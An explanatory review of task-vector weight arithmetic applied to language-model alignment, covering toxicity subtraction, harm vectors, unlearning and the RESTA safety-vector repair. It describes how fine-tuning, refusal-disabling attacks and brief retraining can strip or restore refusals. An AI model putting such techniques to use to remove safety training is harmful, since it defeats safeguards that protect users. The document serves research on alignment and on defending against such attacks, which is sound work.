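# Task vectors and weight arithmetic for adding, removing and restoring alignment traits in language models

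## What is a task vector, and what can be done with it?

A task vector is the change that a round of training makes to a neural network's weights, the numbers that training sets. It equals the weights after the round minus the weights before it, so it has one entry per weight. Anyone who has the vector can scale it, flip its sign, or add it to another copy of the network. *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic* (Ilharco, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2022) introduced the term and tested these operations mostly on image classifiers. Researchers have since applied the same arithmetic to the safety behaviour of language models.

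### Weights, training and alignment

A neural network passes its input through layers of simple units, and each weight sets how strongly one unit acts on another. Large language models have billions of weights. Training adjusts them in gradient steps. In each step, the training program measures the model's error on some examples, then changes every weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error.

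The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written by over 100 independent experts, divides this training into stages. In pre-training, developers feed the model billions or trillions of examples over weeks or months to produce a base model with broad knowledge. Post-training then adapts the base model to its use. Supervised fine-tuning continues the training on a chosen dataset, and reinforcement learning from human feedback rewards outputs that people prefer and penalises those they don't. "Fine-tuning" on its own usually means any further training of a model that already works.

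Alignment training is the part of post-training that aims at dispositions more than skills, such as refusing harmful requests, avoiding toxic language and being honest. Like all other training, it changes the model's weights. Subtracting the weights before alignment training from the weights after it therefore gives a task vector, just as it does for training a model to recognise traffic signs.

### The definition, with two weights

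All the operations run entry by entry over the whole list of weights:

task vector = fine-tuned weights − starting weights

edited weights = weights + coefficient × task vector

Papers usually write τ for the vector and λ for the coefficient. If a toy network has two weights that start at (1.0, 0.5) and fine-tuning moves them to (1.3, 0.1), the task vector is (0.3, −0.4). Adding it to the starting weights with λ = 1 gives exactly the fine-tuned model, and adding it with λ = 0.5 gives (1.15, 0.30), halfway between the two. Subtracting it with λ = 0.5 gives (0.85, 0.70), which is on the opposite side of the start from the fine-tuned weights. Fine-tuning never reached that point, and the definition doesn't guarantee that a network with those weights behaves sensibly, so it has to be tested.

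Now suppose a different fine-tune from the same start ends at (1.4, 0.8), so its task vector is (0.4, 0.3). Researchers compare task vectors using cosine similarity, which measures how closely their directions match, regardless of length. It is 1 for the same direction, 0 for a right angle and −1 for opposite directions. Here it is 0 because 0.3 × 0.4 − 0.4 × 0.3 = 0, so moving along one vector produces no movement along the other. Adding both vectors to the starting weights, each with coefficient 0.5, gives (1.35, 0.45), which is also the average of the two fine-tuned models. Weight averaging, an older practice, is therefore a special case of task arithmetic.

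In real models the weights sit in large matrices, and many fine-tunes learn only a compressed change to each one. *LoRA* (Hu, Shen and colleagues, 2021) introduced the most popular way of doing this, low-rank adaptation. It freezes the original matrix and learns a change of the form BA, the product of a tall, thin matrix B and a short, wide matrix A. The rank of a matrix is the number of independent directions in its output, and the rank of BA is at most the length of the narrow side that B and A share. A full change to a 1,000-by-1,000 matrix takes a million numbers, while B and A at rank 4 hold 8,000 in total. Hu and colleagues applied rank 4 to a subset of the matrices in GPT-3, a language model with 175 billion weights, and cut the file for each fine-tune from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes.

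*From Memorization to Parameter Interference* (2025) points out that a LoRA update, BA, equals the fine-tuned matrix minus the original one, up to a fixed scaling factor, so it is already a task vector. Hu and colleagues described switching a deployed model from one task to another by subtracting BA and adding a different B′A′.

### Negation

Subtracting a task vector should make the model worse at the task. Ilharco and colleagues tested this on CLIP, a family of models that classify images by matching them to text labels. They fine-tuned CLIP separately on eight tasks, including recognizing car models, traffic signs, handwritten digits and satellite photographs, and then subtracted each task vector from the original model. As a control, they measured accuracy on ImageNet, a standard test of object recognition that the edit should not affect. In the largest model, ViT-L/14, average accuracy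 fell from 64.8% to 19.0% on the targeted tasks and from 75.5% to 72.9% on ImageNet.

The effect depended on the vector's direction. A random vector with the same size in each layer lowered ImageNet accuracy by the same 2.6 points but reduced accuracy on the targeted tasks only to 60.9%. Gradient ascent, which trains the model to increase its error on a task, reduced accuracy on the targeted tasks to 3.9% but badly damaged the model, whose ImageNet accuracy fell to 16.3%.

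I would not lean too hard on the small ImageNet loss, though.

For each edit, the researchers picked the largest coefficient that kept at least 95% of the original control accuracy. The procedure therefore limited the loss on the control task, and the finding is how far accuracy on the targeted tasks fell within that limit. The researchers call this effect "forgetting", which is a little loose. Accuracy on handwritten digits fell from 76.4% to 2.7%, well below the roughly 10% expected from random guessing, so the edited model could still distinguish digits to some extent.

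The effect was also uneven. Scene recognition fell only from 68.3% to 50.8%. In general, the less fine-tuning had improved a task, the less negation reduced performance on it. Ilharco and colleagues count this as a limit of the method. A behaviour that the model already shows strongly is harder to subtract, perhaps because further training on it gives no clear direction. For such cases they suggest a diluted form of gradient ascent, in which the wrecked model's weights are mixed with the original weights. This gave a better trade-off than negation did. The limit on negation is a problem for alignment, because the behaviour to remove may well be one that the model shows often.

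### Addition

Adding task vectors can give one model the skills of several. Researchers fine-tune copies of a model on different tasks, sum the task vectors, and apply the sum to the original model. Because some tasks are harder than others, they report normalised accuracy, which is the combined model's accuracy on each task divided by that of the model fine-tuned for that task, averaged across tasks. Adding pairs of vectors gave a normalised accuracy of 98.9%. When all eight vectors were available, the best combined model reached 91.2%.

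Ordinary training on all eight datasets at once did slightly better, reaching 99.4%. But combining the task vectors required no training data, and adding a ninth task would take only one more fine-tune and a new sum, while joint training would have to start over. The method also worked on text. Ilharco and colleagues downloaded six versions of T5, a text model, that other people had fine-tuned for tasks as different as summarising news and judging film reviews. Pairs of these kept 96.7% on average, with more variation from pair to pair.

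Task vectors from different image tasks were mostly close to perpendicular. The exceptions were between similar tasks, with higher cosine similarities between the digit and traffic-sign tasks and between the two satellite tasks. Ilharco and colleagues speculated that the near-right angles let the vectors be added without much interference.

The same eight tasks are still a standard test, and *A Spectral Framework for Universal Proxy Regularization in Model Merging* (2026) uses them. Plain addition now serves as a baseline. In Cho and Jang's comparison in *Not All Task Vectors Need Equal Rank* (2026), it keeps 88.7% of specialist accuracy on ViT-L/14, a little under the 2022 figure. The method from Crisostomi's doctoral thesis, *Model Merging* (2026), keeps 97.0%, and the best newer methods keep about 98.6% to 98.8%. These methods split each task vector into its main directions and reduce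 the clashes between them before combining.

Cho and Jang also found that plain addition gets worse as more vectors are added, falling from 88.7% with eight tasks to 78.1% with twenty. When the eight specialists are LoRA fine-tunes, plain addition keeps only 74.4%, while the best method keeps 89.7%. A good result with fully fine-tuned models therefore doesn't necessarily carry over to LoRA, which many people use to fine-tune language models.

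### Analogy

An analogy uses addition and subtraction together. If A is to B as C is to D, then the vector for C, plus the vector for B, minus the vector for A, should help with D. Ilharco and colleagues explain it with lions. Suppose there are no sketches of lions to train on, but plenty of sketches of dogs and photographs of both animals. Then:

sketched lions ≈ sketched dogs + photographed lions − photographed dogs

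The actual experiment used 125 classes of object, which the researchers split into two halves in place of dog and lion. Accuracy on the missing group was on average 3.4 percentage points higher than the original model's, roughly the same gain as training on a hundred labelled examples would have given.

Another experiment has more spectacular numbers and is, I think, weaker evidence.</thinking> 

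The researchers collected 50 web images each of kings, queens, men and women, and built a "king" vector by adding the task vectors for queen and man and subtracting the one for woman. This raised ViT-L/14's accuracy on kings from 0% to 100% and lowered its ImageNet accuracy by one percentage point. The smallest CLIP model reached 30% on kings. The 0% baseline is artificial, because CLIP's pre-training data included many images of kings and the researchers named the new class "something" to keep the model from recognising it by its label. The edit therefore attached a new name to a category the model had already been trained on.

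The gains on text were modest. The team combined a vector from labelled Amazon reviews with vectors from unlabelled Amazon and Yelp text to classify the sentiment of Yelp reviews without labelled Yelp data. The smallest T5 model's accuracy rose from 88.6% to 89.9%, compared with 91.1% when trained on labelled Yelp reviews. The largest model gained 0.1 percentage points.

### How a weight edit differs from prompting, training and steering

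Developers have other ways to change what a language model does. A system prompt, which is text that the developer places ahead of the user's conversation, changes the model's input but not its weights. Further training changes the weights through gradient steps, which require data and hardware. While the model runs, activation steering adds a vector to its activations, the intermediate values it computes for the input. This leaves the text and the weights unchanged, and the effect ends when the operator stops adding the vector.

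*From Weights to Activations* (Ostermann, Gurgurov and colleagues, 2026) compares a model's possible behaviours to a landscape in which fine-tuning reshapes the land, prompting moves the starting point, and steering deflects the path. Task arithmetic belongs with fine-tuning because it changes the model's weights, so everyone who runs the edited model gets the change.

The similar names make it easy to confuse task vectors, which are changes to a model's weights, with steering vectors, which are applied to its activations. Ostermann and colleagues, for example, cite the 2022 task vectors as evidence that steering vectors combine well. But according to *First-Order Steering* (2026), existing methods still struggle to apply several activation vectors at once, whereas weight changes combine with high accuracy. Results about one kind of vector therefore can't be assumed to hold for the other.

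These methods also differ in permanence. *Transmuting prompts into weights* (2025) describes a continuum from volatile prompts through transient activation vectors to rigid weights. "Rigid" is too strong for task arithmetic, because anyone who kept the vector and the coefficient can subtract the edit and recover the earlier weights, apart from rounding error.

Task vectors are appealing mainly because they make a model easy to edit. Once the vectors exist, an edit needs no gradient steps or training data, only one pass of addition over the weights. Trying another coefficient means evaluating the model again, but not retraining it. The edited model has the same size and speed as before, whereas a system prompt adds processing to every conversation. Many of the fine-tuned models needed to make vectors are also free to download. In 2022, Ilharco and colleagues counted over 3,000 public models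 that started from the text model BERT-base. Each vector still requires a fine-tuning run, and choosing a coefficient requires held-out test data.

Weight arithmetic requires models with the same architecture, because otherwise their entries don't line up. In the 2022 experiments, the models also started from the same pre-trained weights. Song and Zheng (2026), in *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models*, call a shared start the most important factor behind successful merging, which means combining several models' weights without further training. Networks trained from different random starting weights can compute the same thing with their units in a different order, in which case adding their weights entry by entry mixes unrelated parts.

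### Three uses in alignment

Alignment researchers have used this arithmetic in three ways. The most direct is to remove a bad trait. Researchers train a copy of the model to misbehave, compute the task vector, and subtract it from the original model's weights. Ilharco and colleagues did this in the same paper by training GPT-2 on toxic text.

Researchers also try to restore traits that a model has lost. Later fine-tuning can weaken an aligned model's refusals, even unintentionally, and the owner may have neither the data nor the budget to repeat the alignment training. Researchers propose adding a safety vector, which is the weights of an aligned model minus those of a counterpart without its safety training. Adding this vector to a different fine-tuned model has the same form as the lion analogy.

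The remaining use is merging an aligned model with a specialist model, such as one for medicine or programming, in the hope that the merged model keeps both the specialist's skill and the aligned model's refusals.

Researchers mostly score such edits by attack success rate, the share of harmful requests that a model answers with harmful content. A model that complies with 30 out of 200 harmful requests has a rate of 15%, and a lower rate is safer. A model that refuses everything or produces only gibberish also scores 0%, so the rate means little without a control task.

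Control tasks are harder to choose for alignment traits than for images. Handwritten digits look very different from satellite photographs, so each of the eight task vectors had its own kind of input, and a change on ImageNet was easy to recognise as a side effect. Honesty and refusal can show in the answer to almost any prompt, including the prompts in the control task.

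## Can a harmful trait be subtracted from a model?

Subtraction can remove a harmful trait to some extent. In 2022, subtracting a task vector for toxicity made a language model write toxic text far less often, with little harm to its other writing. Attempts on larger models have run into more problems, and researchers now mostly cut the vector down before subtracting it.

### The GPT-2 experiment

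Ilharco and colleagues first trained GPT-2 Large, a 2019 model that continues the text it receives, to be more toxic. They used comments that scored above 0.8 in Civil Comments, a collection of online comments with toxicity scores between 0 and 1. After five passes through the data with the ordinary objective of predicting the next word, 57% of the model's outputs were toxic. The researchers subtracted the original weights from the new ones to get a toxic vector, then subtracted a multiple of that vector from the original weights.

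They then had the original and edited models each write 1,000 texts. Every text began with "I don't care if this is controversial", because the original model rarely wrote anything toxic unprompted. Detoxify, an automatic classifier, rated 4.8% of the original model's texts as toxic, compared with 0.8% of the edited model's.

The control task was to predict the text of Wikipedia articles, from a collection called WikiText-103. The measure was perplexity:

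perplexity = exp(−average of log p)

Here p is the probability the model gave to each word that actually came next (strictly, each token, which may be part of a word). A model that always divided its probability equally among 16 words, one of them correct, would have a perplexity of 16. Lower perplexity is better. GPT-2 Large's perplexity rose from 16.4 to 16.9, which means the typical probability it gave to the correct word fell from about 6.1% to 5.9%.

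As in the image experiments, the researchers set a limit on the damage in advance and reported the largest coefficient that kept perplexity within 0.5 points of the original model's.

Gradient ascent on the toxic comments, one of the baselines, reduced the toxic share to zero, but perplexity rose above ten billion, so the model had stopped producing usable language. A random vector of the same size left toxicity and perplexity unchanged, so not every disturbance of the weights makes GPT-2 less toxic. The obvious alternative, training the model on comments with toxicity scores below 0.2, left 1.8% of texts toxic and raised perplexity to 17.2. Subtraction did better on both measures, though the difference in toxicity was small, at 8 toxic texts against 18.

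Toxicity fell less in smaller versions of the model. The toxic share of outputs dropped from 4.3% to 1.8% in GPT-2 Medium and from 3.7% to 2.5% in GPT-2 Small. Ilharco and colleagues saw plenty of room for improvement even in the large model on the hardest part of RealToxicityPrompts, a set of prompts that tend to draw out toxic text. GPT-2 also had no refusal behaviour that subtraction could damage, and few abilities whose loss a perplexity score would miss. The experiment is best read as an early sign that the arithmetic could work on a behaviour as well as on a skill.

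It is also more surprising that subtracting vectors works than that adding them does. A model halfway between the original and the toxic fine-tune lies between two working models. Subtraction moves the weights past the original in the opposite direction, where no training run went. Ilharco and colleagues call this extrapolation. It assumes that if moving one way makes the model more toxic, moving the other way should make it less so. But toxicity can't fall below zero, so beyond some coefficient, moving the weights further only damages the model.

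### Subtracting a LoRA module

A LoRA module stores the change to each weight matrix as a product, BA. In *Composing Parameter-Efficient Modules with Arithmetic Operations*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2023) subtracted such a module by negating B and leaving A unchanged. Negating both matrices would have no effect, because (−B)(−A) = BA.

They repeated the GPT-2 Large experiment with this method:

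| Model | Toxic texts | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| Original GPT-2 Large | 5.8% | 16.44 |
| Toxic full fine-tune subtracted | 2.0% | 16.94 |
| Toxic LoRA module subtracted | 0.1% | 16.67 |

In 2022, the same base model had scored 4.8%, and subtracting a full fine-tune had lowered that to 0.8%, so the exact figures depend on the set-up. With the LoRA module added, 34.3% of GPT-2's texts were toxic, compared with 50.2% after the full fine-tune, yet subtracting the LoRA module worked better. On image tasks, by contrast, weaker fine-tunes had given weaker negation. Zhang and colleagues suggest that LoRA changes far fewer weights and so disturbs fewer unrelated abilities.

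They also tried the method on Alpaca-LoRA, a version of the language model LLaMA that follows instructions. This needed toxic examples in the form of instructions and answers. They took toxic comments from Civil Comments and had ChatGPT write an instruction for each, which gave 26,792 pairs. Then they continued training Alpaca's own module on these pairs and subtracted 0.4 times the change:

new module = 1.4 × original module − 0.4 × toxic module

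On 100 toxic instructions, the share of toxic answers fell from 20% to 6%. On 100 ordinary instructions, there were no toxic answers before or after the edit. GPT-4 rated the edited model as slightly more helpful on the toxic instructions (7.13 against 6.85) and slightly less helpful on the ordinary ones (7.63 against 7.87). Human ratings differed in the same directions. Zhang and colleagues conclude that ordinary performance didn't suffer. That is a fair conclusion from such a small drop on 100 prompts, but a larger test might have found a real decline. The test was also favorable to the method because they built its instructions in nearly the same way as the training data.

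### What else a toxic vector contains

A model trained on toxic comments also learns to write short, informal, grammatical English, and with instruction data it learns to answer questions. The vector includes all of this, so subtracting it removes these skills along with the toxicity. *SoK*, a survey of methods for making language models forget, states that subtraction should work in theory if the unwanted task is irrelevant to the tasks worth keeping or contradicts them (*SoK*, 2025). Toxic writing doesn't fit neatly into either case because it relies on some of the same skills as other writing.

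*Separate the Wheat from the Chaff* (Hu, Li and colleagues, 2023) shows how a model's output degrades when subtraction also removes useful abilities. They trained one LoRA module for LLaMA-7B on ordinary instructions (the "expert") and another on false answers (the "anti-expert"), then subtracted the second from the first. The text became repetitive with coefficients above 0.6, and problems were already appearing at 0.6. Asked whether a tortoise or a hare is faster in real life, the edited model chose the tortoise and then kept repeating itself about its shell. At 1.0 the answer was completely garbled.

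Their remedy is to split the anti-expert first. They treat each row of a weight matrix as a vector and proceed as follows:

1. Scale the expert's row and the anti-expert's row to length 1 and add them. The sum points midway between the two, and they take this as the direction of general ability.
2. Find the part of the anti-expert's row that lies along that direction.
3. Remove this part. What remains is the "deficiency", and only that gets multiplied by the coefficient and subtracted from the expert's row.

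Suppose the expert's row is (1, 0) and the anti-expert's is (0.6, 0.8). The direction midway between them is (2, 1) up to scale, and the part of the anti-expert along it is (0.8, 0.4), which leaves a deficiency of (−0.2, 0.4). With a coefficient of 1, subtracting the whole anti-expert gives (0.4, −0.8), so the component along the expert's original direction falls from 1 to 0.4. Subtracting only the deficiency gives (1.2, −0.4), which raises that component to 1.2.

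The same recipe with a toxic anti-expert gave these results on 200 instructions, half of them toxic:

| Expert's training data | Expert alone | Direct subtraction | Extraction, then subtraction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca-GPT4 | 12.5% toxic | 10.0% | 6.0% |
| WizardLM | 14.5% toxic | 16.0% | 10.5% |

Each edited model used its best coefficient, and Hu, Li and colleagues excluded any model that repeated itself too much. The benefit for truthfulness was smaller. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, the Alpaca-GPT4 model's share of true answers rose from 31.3% to 34.6%, compared with 32.3% using direct subtraction. The idea that the midway direction represents "general ability" is a hypothesis, which the geometry doesn't guarantee. Still, the better results show that it matters which part of the vector is subtracted.

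Damirchi, Abbasnejad and colleagues (2025), in *Decomposing Task Vectors for Refined Model Editing*, extended the idea by comparing the toxic vector with unrelated fine-tunes. They fine-tuned Llama-2-7B on toxic data and downloaded seven other fine-tunes of the same model, including ones trained on physics, Roman history and general instructions. If training on physics and training on toxic data both move the weights in the same direction, that direction probably isn't about toxicity.

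Damirchi and colleagues' method works on one weight matrix at a time. The singular value decomposition factorises the change that a fine-tune made to a matrix as W = UΣVᵀ, where the columns of U are the output directions that the fine-tune affected. The projection P = UUᵀ keeps the part of any vector that lies in those directions and deletes the rest. Applying the projections of two fine-tunes in turn leaves a direction unchanged if both fine-tunes affected it, and removes it if it is at right angles to everything that one of them affected. In intermediate cases, the fraction that survives (the eigenvalue of P₁P₂) is the squared cosine of the angle between the two sets of directions. The method counts a direction as shared if this fraction exceeds 0.85, which means an angle of less than about 23 degrees. It then deletes the shared part from the toxic vector and subtracts the remainder from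 the model. The changes must be low-rank, because a full-rank change to a square matrix affects every direction, so everything would count as shared.

The toxicity scores come from RealToxicityPrompts and ToxiGen, a machine-written dataset that focuses on implicit hate speech. The control score averages results from four tests of reasoning, knowledge and question answering.

| Llama-2-7B | ToxiGen (lower is better) | RealToxicityPrompts (lower is better) | Control tasks (higher is better) |
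|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 79.1 | 51.4 | 35.9 |
| Whole toxic vector subtracted | 73.1 | 17.3 | 31.5 |
| Only the unique part subtracted | 32.1 | 5.9 | 34.2 to 34.7 |

Damirchi and colleagues' conclusion that plain task vectors fail to reduce toxicity effectively holds for ToxiGen but not for RealToxicityPrompts, where plain subtraction removed two-thirds of the toxicity. Its more consistent fault was that it damaged other abilities. Accuracy on BIG-Bench Hard, a set of difficult reasoning problems, fell from 39.0 to 30.1. The paper's headline 47% reduction in toxicity is a drop of 47 percentage points, from 79.1 to 32.1, which is a relative reduction of about 59%.

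The best support for their explanation comes from varying the number of comparison models. When they used only two vectors to find the toxic part, performance on the control tasks fell most as the coefficient grew. With the full set, it fell more slowly. This is expected if each extra fine-tuned model helps identify more of the ordinary language ability contained in the toxic vector.

Some researchers try to get a cleaner vector in other ways. *SoK* describes a method that fine-tunes several times with different settings and keeps only the entries whose sign agrees every time. *Understanding and Enforcing Weight Disentanglement in Task Arithmetic* (2026) presents OrthoReg, which pushes the vectors of different tasks towards right angles during fine-tuning. In one comparison on the image model ViT-L/14, OrthoReg lowered accuracy on the unwanted task by a further 10.18 percentage points.

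### Subtracting harmful compliance from a chat model

Toxic language is fairly easy to spot in a text. A willingness to help with fraud is a different kind of trait, and chat models have already been trained against it. In *Safety Arithmetic*, Hazra, Layek and colleagues (2024) tried subtraction on two such models, Llama 2 Chat and Mistral Instruct, each with 7 billion weights.

Their method edits the model's weights and also uses activation steering. To edit the weights, they fine-tune the chat model on harmful questions with harmful answers and subtract the original weights from the result, which gives a harm vector. They set all but the largest 10% of its entries to zero and subtract this trimmed vector from the model. To steer the activations, they pair each of about 30 harmful questions with a safe and an unsafe answer and record the model's activations at the last token of each. They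 extract one main direction from the differences and add it at every layer and every token while the model runs.

Hazra and colleagues tested the parts separately and together. These are attack success rates, with GPT-4 as the judge, on HEx-PHI (330 harmful instructions) and AdvBench (about 500):

| Edit | Changes | Llama 2, HEx-PHI | Llama 2, AdvBench | Mistral, HEx-PHI | Mistral, AdvBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
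| None | – | 42.42% | 19.81% | 54.55% | 60.96% |
| Whole harm vector subtracted | weights | 39.70% | 21.73% | 57.58% | 63.08% |
| Trimmed harm vector subtracted | weights | 24.85% | 12.88% | 40.00% | 39.81% |
| Steering only | activations | 23.94% | 14.62% | 47.58% | 44.23% |
| Trimmed vector and steering | both | 11.82% | 6.15% | 35.15% | 24.23% |

The often-quoted fall from 42.42% to 11.82% is therefore not a result for weight arithmetic alone. On that test the weight edit and the steering did about equally well separately, and the combination roughly halved the rate again. (The running text of *Safety Arithmetic* credits the plain task vector with 24.85%, but the results table gives that figure to the trimmed one.)

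Subtracting the whole harm vector made the model less safe in nine out of ten cases, across five sets of harmful questions and two models. Hazra and colleagues did not systematically search for the best coefficient, so a smaller one might have worked better. They also found that scores on MMLU, a broad knowledge test, dropped as they kept more of the vector's entries, which fits the idea that most of those entries have little to do with harm.

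Plain subtraction did reduce harmful compliance in specialist models whose safety was already poor. The mathematics model WizardMath complied with 79.62% of AdvBench requests before the edit and 50.77% after it, and trimming made almost no difference (51.35%). This may be because harmful fine-tuning mostly removes a chat model's refusals. Reversing that change could help a model that has lost its refusals, but it might not add more to a model that still has them. If so, this subtraction is similar to adding a safety vector, since both move the weights from a less safe version towards a safer one.

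The full method lowered Llama 2's MMLU score only slightly, from 46.9% to 45.6%. The model also refused fewer harmless requests that merely sound dangerous (8.7%, down from 17.8%), so its low attack success rate did not come from refusing everything.

### Erased or suppressed?

A model can stop showing a trait without losing it. An edit may make toxic text less likely while leaving everything needed to produce it in the weights. The image model that scored far below chance on handwritten digits after negation hints at this, since a model that had lost the ability to recognize digits would be expected to score near chance.

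Unlearning, the removal of particular data or knowledge from a trained model, has a clear standard for erasure, which is that the edited model should match one retrained without the unwanted data. *Unmerge* (2026) applies this standard to negated task vectors in image classifiers, with a score that penalises removing too much as well as too little. The standard is impractical for toxicity in a large language model, because it would require repeating pre-training on text with all the toxicity removed.

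Artificial facts make the comparison practical. TOFU, a common unlearning benchmark, has 4,000 questions and answers about 200 fictional authors. Researchers train a model on all of them, try to remove 1%, 5% or 10%, and compare the result with a model never trained on that portion. In *Per-parameter Task Arithmetic for Unlearning in Large Language Models*, Cai, Ye and colleagues (2026) included plain task vectors in such a test, using a Llama 3.2 model with 1 billion weights. They measured extraction strength, which is higher when a model can reproduce more of the answers it memorised.

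| Model | Facts to forget (lower is better) | Facts to keep (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 0.726 | 0.737 |
| Retrained without the facts | 0.064 | 0.748 |
| Plain task vector subtracted | 0.059 | 0.207 |
| Scaled task vector subtracted | 0.072 to 0.080 | 0.376 to 0.414 |

Plain subtraction removed the target almost exactly as well as retraining did, and took most of the other authors with it. To limit the damage, Cai and colleagues give each weight its own coefficient. They measure how strongly the weight affects the model's error on the facts to forget (g_f) and on the facts to keep (g_r), and in the simpler version set

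coefficient = |g_f| / (|g_f| + |g_r|)

A weight that matters three times as much for the unwanted facts gets a coefficient of 0.75. Using such coefficients nearly doubled what the model retained and worked better than the training-based methods in the same test, but the result was still much worse than the retrained model.

TOFU is also an easier case than toxicity. The researchers know which fine-tuning run added the facts, so they are reversing a known change. GPT-2 learned its toxicity during pre-training, so a vector from Civil Comments is only a guess at how the weights encode it.

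Even a perfect score on TOFU would not show that the behaviour was erased. *PrivUn* (2026) notes that TOFU and two other standard benchmarks, MUSE and WMDP, test only against an attacker who reads the model's outputs. An attacker who has the weights can train the model further. If a few examples restore the old behaviour much faster than a model without it could learn it, the edit only suppressed the behaviour.

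*Unlearning Isn't Deletion* (2025) shows that data can look erased in tests that involve no training, even when retraining can restore the model's performance on it. The researchers used gradient ascent to make Yi-6B, a language model, forget a set of data, and its score on that data fell from 78.90 to about zero. Jailbreaks, worked examples in the prompt and lower-precision weights all failed to recover anything, but brief retraining brought the score back to 78.21.

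That experiment used gradient ascent, so it doesn't prove that task vectors behave the same way. The ease of relearning also varies. *UNO* (2025) compared unlearned image generators with retrained ones under the same relearning attack. The unlearned generators of handwritten digits resisted relearning better than the retrained model, while those of celebrity faces recovered the forgotten attribute more easily.

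Hazra and colleagues attacked their models with ORTHO, a technique for disabling refusals that requires access to the model's internals. If weight subtraction had removed the ability to give harmful answers, disabling refusals should have changed little. On HarmBench, a set of harmful requests, attack success on the model with only the weight edit rose slightly, from 21.30% to 22.01%. On DangerousQA it rose from 6% to 12.5%, slightly worse than the unedited model under the same attack (10.5%). DangerousQA has only about 200 questions, so the difference between the two models is about four answers, but the doubling is hard to explain if subtraction had erased the ability.

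The toxicity results for GPT-2, Alpaca-LoRA and Llama 2 come from scoring the models' outputs, so they don't show whether the trait was erased or only suppressed. It is safer to assume it was suppressed. Suppression can still be very useful to a company that runs a model on its own servers and doesn't let users fine-tune it, but once the weights are public, anyone with a few hundred toxic comments can try to bring the trait back.

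## How does adding a safety vector repair a fine-tuned model?

Adding a safety vector can restore refusals that an aligned model has lost during later fine-tuning. The best-known version, RESTA, removed roughly 70% to 80% of the harmful answers from fine-tuned Llama 2 models in its original tests. Results on newer models are more mixed. The method also assumes that the damage lies along a single direction, and there is some evidence that it does not.

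### How harmless training weakens refusals

Fine-tuning can weaken a model's safety even when the training data contains nothing harmful. In *When Safety Routing Breaks*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned all the weights of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 100 examples from Alpaca, a dataset of ordinary instructions and answers. The attack success rate on HEx-PHI rose from 6.2% to 75.4%, while the MMLU knowledge score fell from 68.6% to 55.0%. For Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the attack success rate rose from 7.3% to 63.6%, and the MMLU score fell by less than five points. Extra safety training beforehand gave little protection. When a Llama model was first trained on about 10,000 refusals, its attack success rate still rose from 0% to 59.6%.

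The damage varies widely with the method and the data. With LoRA, the Llama model was at 2.4% after training on the same 100 examples and at 44.8% after training on 5,000. *SafeTune* (Seth, Sadhu et al., 2026) used LoRA to fine-tune four models on up to five kinds of harmless data, then averaged their refusal rates over seven sets of harmful requests. The average fell in 15 of 16 cases. Training on mathematics problems lowered it by at most 5.6 percentage points, and training on general instructions lowered it by 26 to 44. Training on programming data lowered it by 0.3 points for Qwen3-4B and 64.5 points for Llama-3.2-3B.

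A repair therefore has to work on damage of very different sizes, usually without anyone knowing the size in advance.

### The assumption behind RESTA

Bhardwaj, Do and Poria (2024), in *Language Models are Homer Simpson!*, introduced RESTA, which is short for "restoring safety through task arithmetic". They suppose that fine-tuning an aligned model moves its weights in two ways at once. One movement teaches the task and does no harm. The other runs backwards along the safety vector:

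compromised weights = ideal fine-tuned weights − λ × safety vector

Here λ stands for the amount of damage, so it is not a coefficient that anyone chooses. The researcher chooses γ, the amount of the safety vector to add back:

repaired weights = compromised weights + γ × safety vector

repaired weights = ideal fine-tuned weights − (λ − γ) × safety vector

The repair is perfect if γ equals λ. Bhardwaj and colleagues set γ to 0.5 for every model. If λ is 0.7, the repair stops 0.2 short of the ideal weights. If λ is 0.3, it overshoots them by 0.2, and the model might then refuse more than it should. With a toy network whose ideal weights are (1.4, 0.8) and whose safety vector is (0.2, 0.4), the two cases look like this:

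| λ | Compromised weights | After adding 0.5 × safety vector | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | (1.26, 0.52) | (1.36, 0.72) | 0.2 short |
| 0.3 | (1.34, 0.68) | (1.44, 0.88) | 0.2 too far |

We can't observe λ because we don't have the ideal weights to compare with. We could estimate it from how far fine-tuning moved the model backwards along the safety vector. In the first toy case this gives exactly 0.7, but only because the ideal movement from the aligned model at (1.0, 1.0) happens to be at right angles to the safety vector. Training a model to follow instructions more readily could easily involve some harmless movement along that vector, which the estimate would count as damage.

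For any compromised model and any λ, some set of weights satisfies the equation, so it can't be wrong by itself. The method's claim is that those weights belong to a model that is both safe and good at its task, and only tests of behaviour can check that.

### Building the safety vector

A safety vector made by subtracting a base model's weights from those of its chat version also contains the effects of helpfulness training, because common alignment methods, such as reinforcement learning from human feedback, train for helpfulness and harmlessness together. Adding this vector to a medical or programming model would therefore also push that model towards being a general chat assistant.

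Bhardwaj and colleagues instead train a copy of the aligned model until it no longer refuses, then subtract the copy's weights from the aligned model's weights. The copy keeps most of its helpfulness and general ability, so these largely cancel, leaving mainly the safety difference. The result probably also reflects the style and subject matter of the copy's training data, which the copy learns just as a toxic fine-tune does.

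*LSSF* (2026) constructs the vector in the same way because weakening a model's guardrails takes much less data than building them. It then reduces the vector to its main components.

This kind of safety vector is a harm vector with its sign reversed. Hazra and colleagues subtracted a harm vector from chat models that still had most of their refusals, whereas RESTA adds a safety vector to models that have lost theirs.

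### Dropping part of the fine-tune

Bhardwaj and colleagues also tested a version of RESTA that first applies DARE ("drop and rescale") to the fine-tune's own task vector. DARE sets each entry of the vector to zero with probability p and divides the remaining entries by 1 − p. With p = 0.3, an entry of 0.07 becomes 0 three times in ten and 0.1 otherwise, so its average is still 0.07.

The DARE step is possible because fine-tunes are highly redundant. Earlier work had removed over 90% of the entries in some task vectors with little loss of skill. Bhardwaj and colleagues argue that having fewer entries opposed to safety lets the safety vector have more effect, though they concede that rescaling may cancel the benefit. On average, rescaling does cancel the effect on λ, since DARE leaves the expected value of every entry unchanged. Consistent with this, DARE without a safety vector lowered the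 share of harmful answers on their main test only from 33.6% to 31.5% after LoRA, and from 22.2% to 22.0% after full fine-tuning.

### Results on Llama 2

The experiments used Llama-2-7B-Chat and five fine-tuning sets: Alpaca in English, Chinese and Hindi, programming tasks, and school mathematics problems. Bhardwaj and colleagues fine-tuned the model on each set twice, once with LoRA and once in full. For each method, they made one safety vector and used it for all five tasks.

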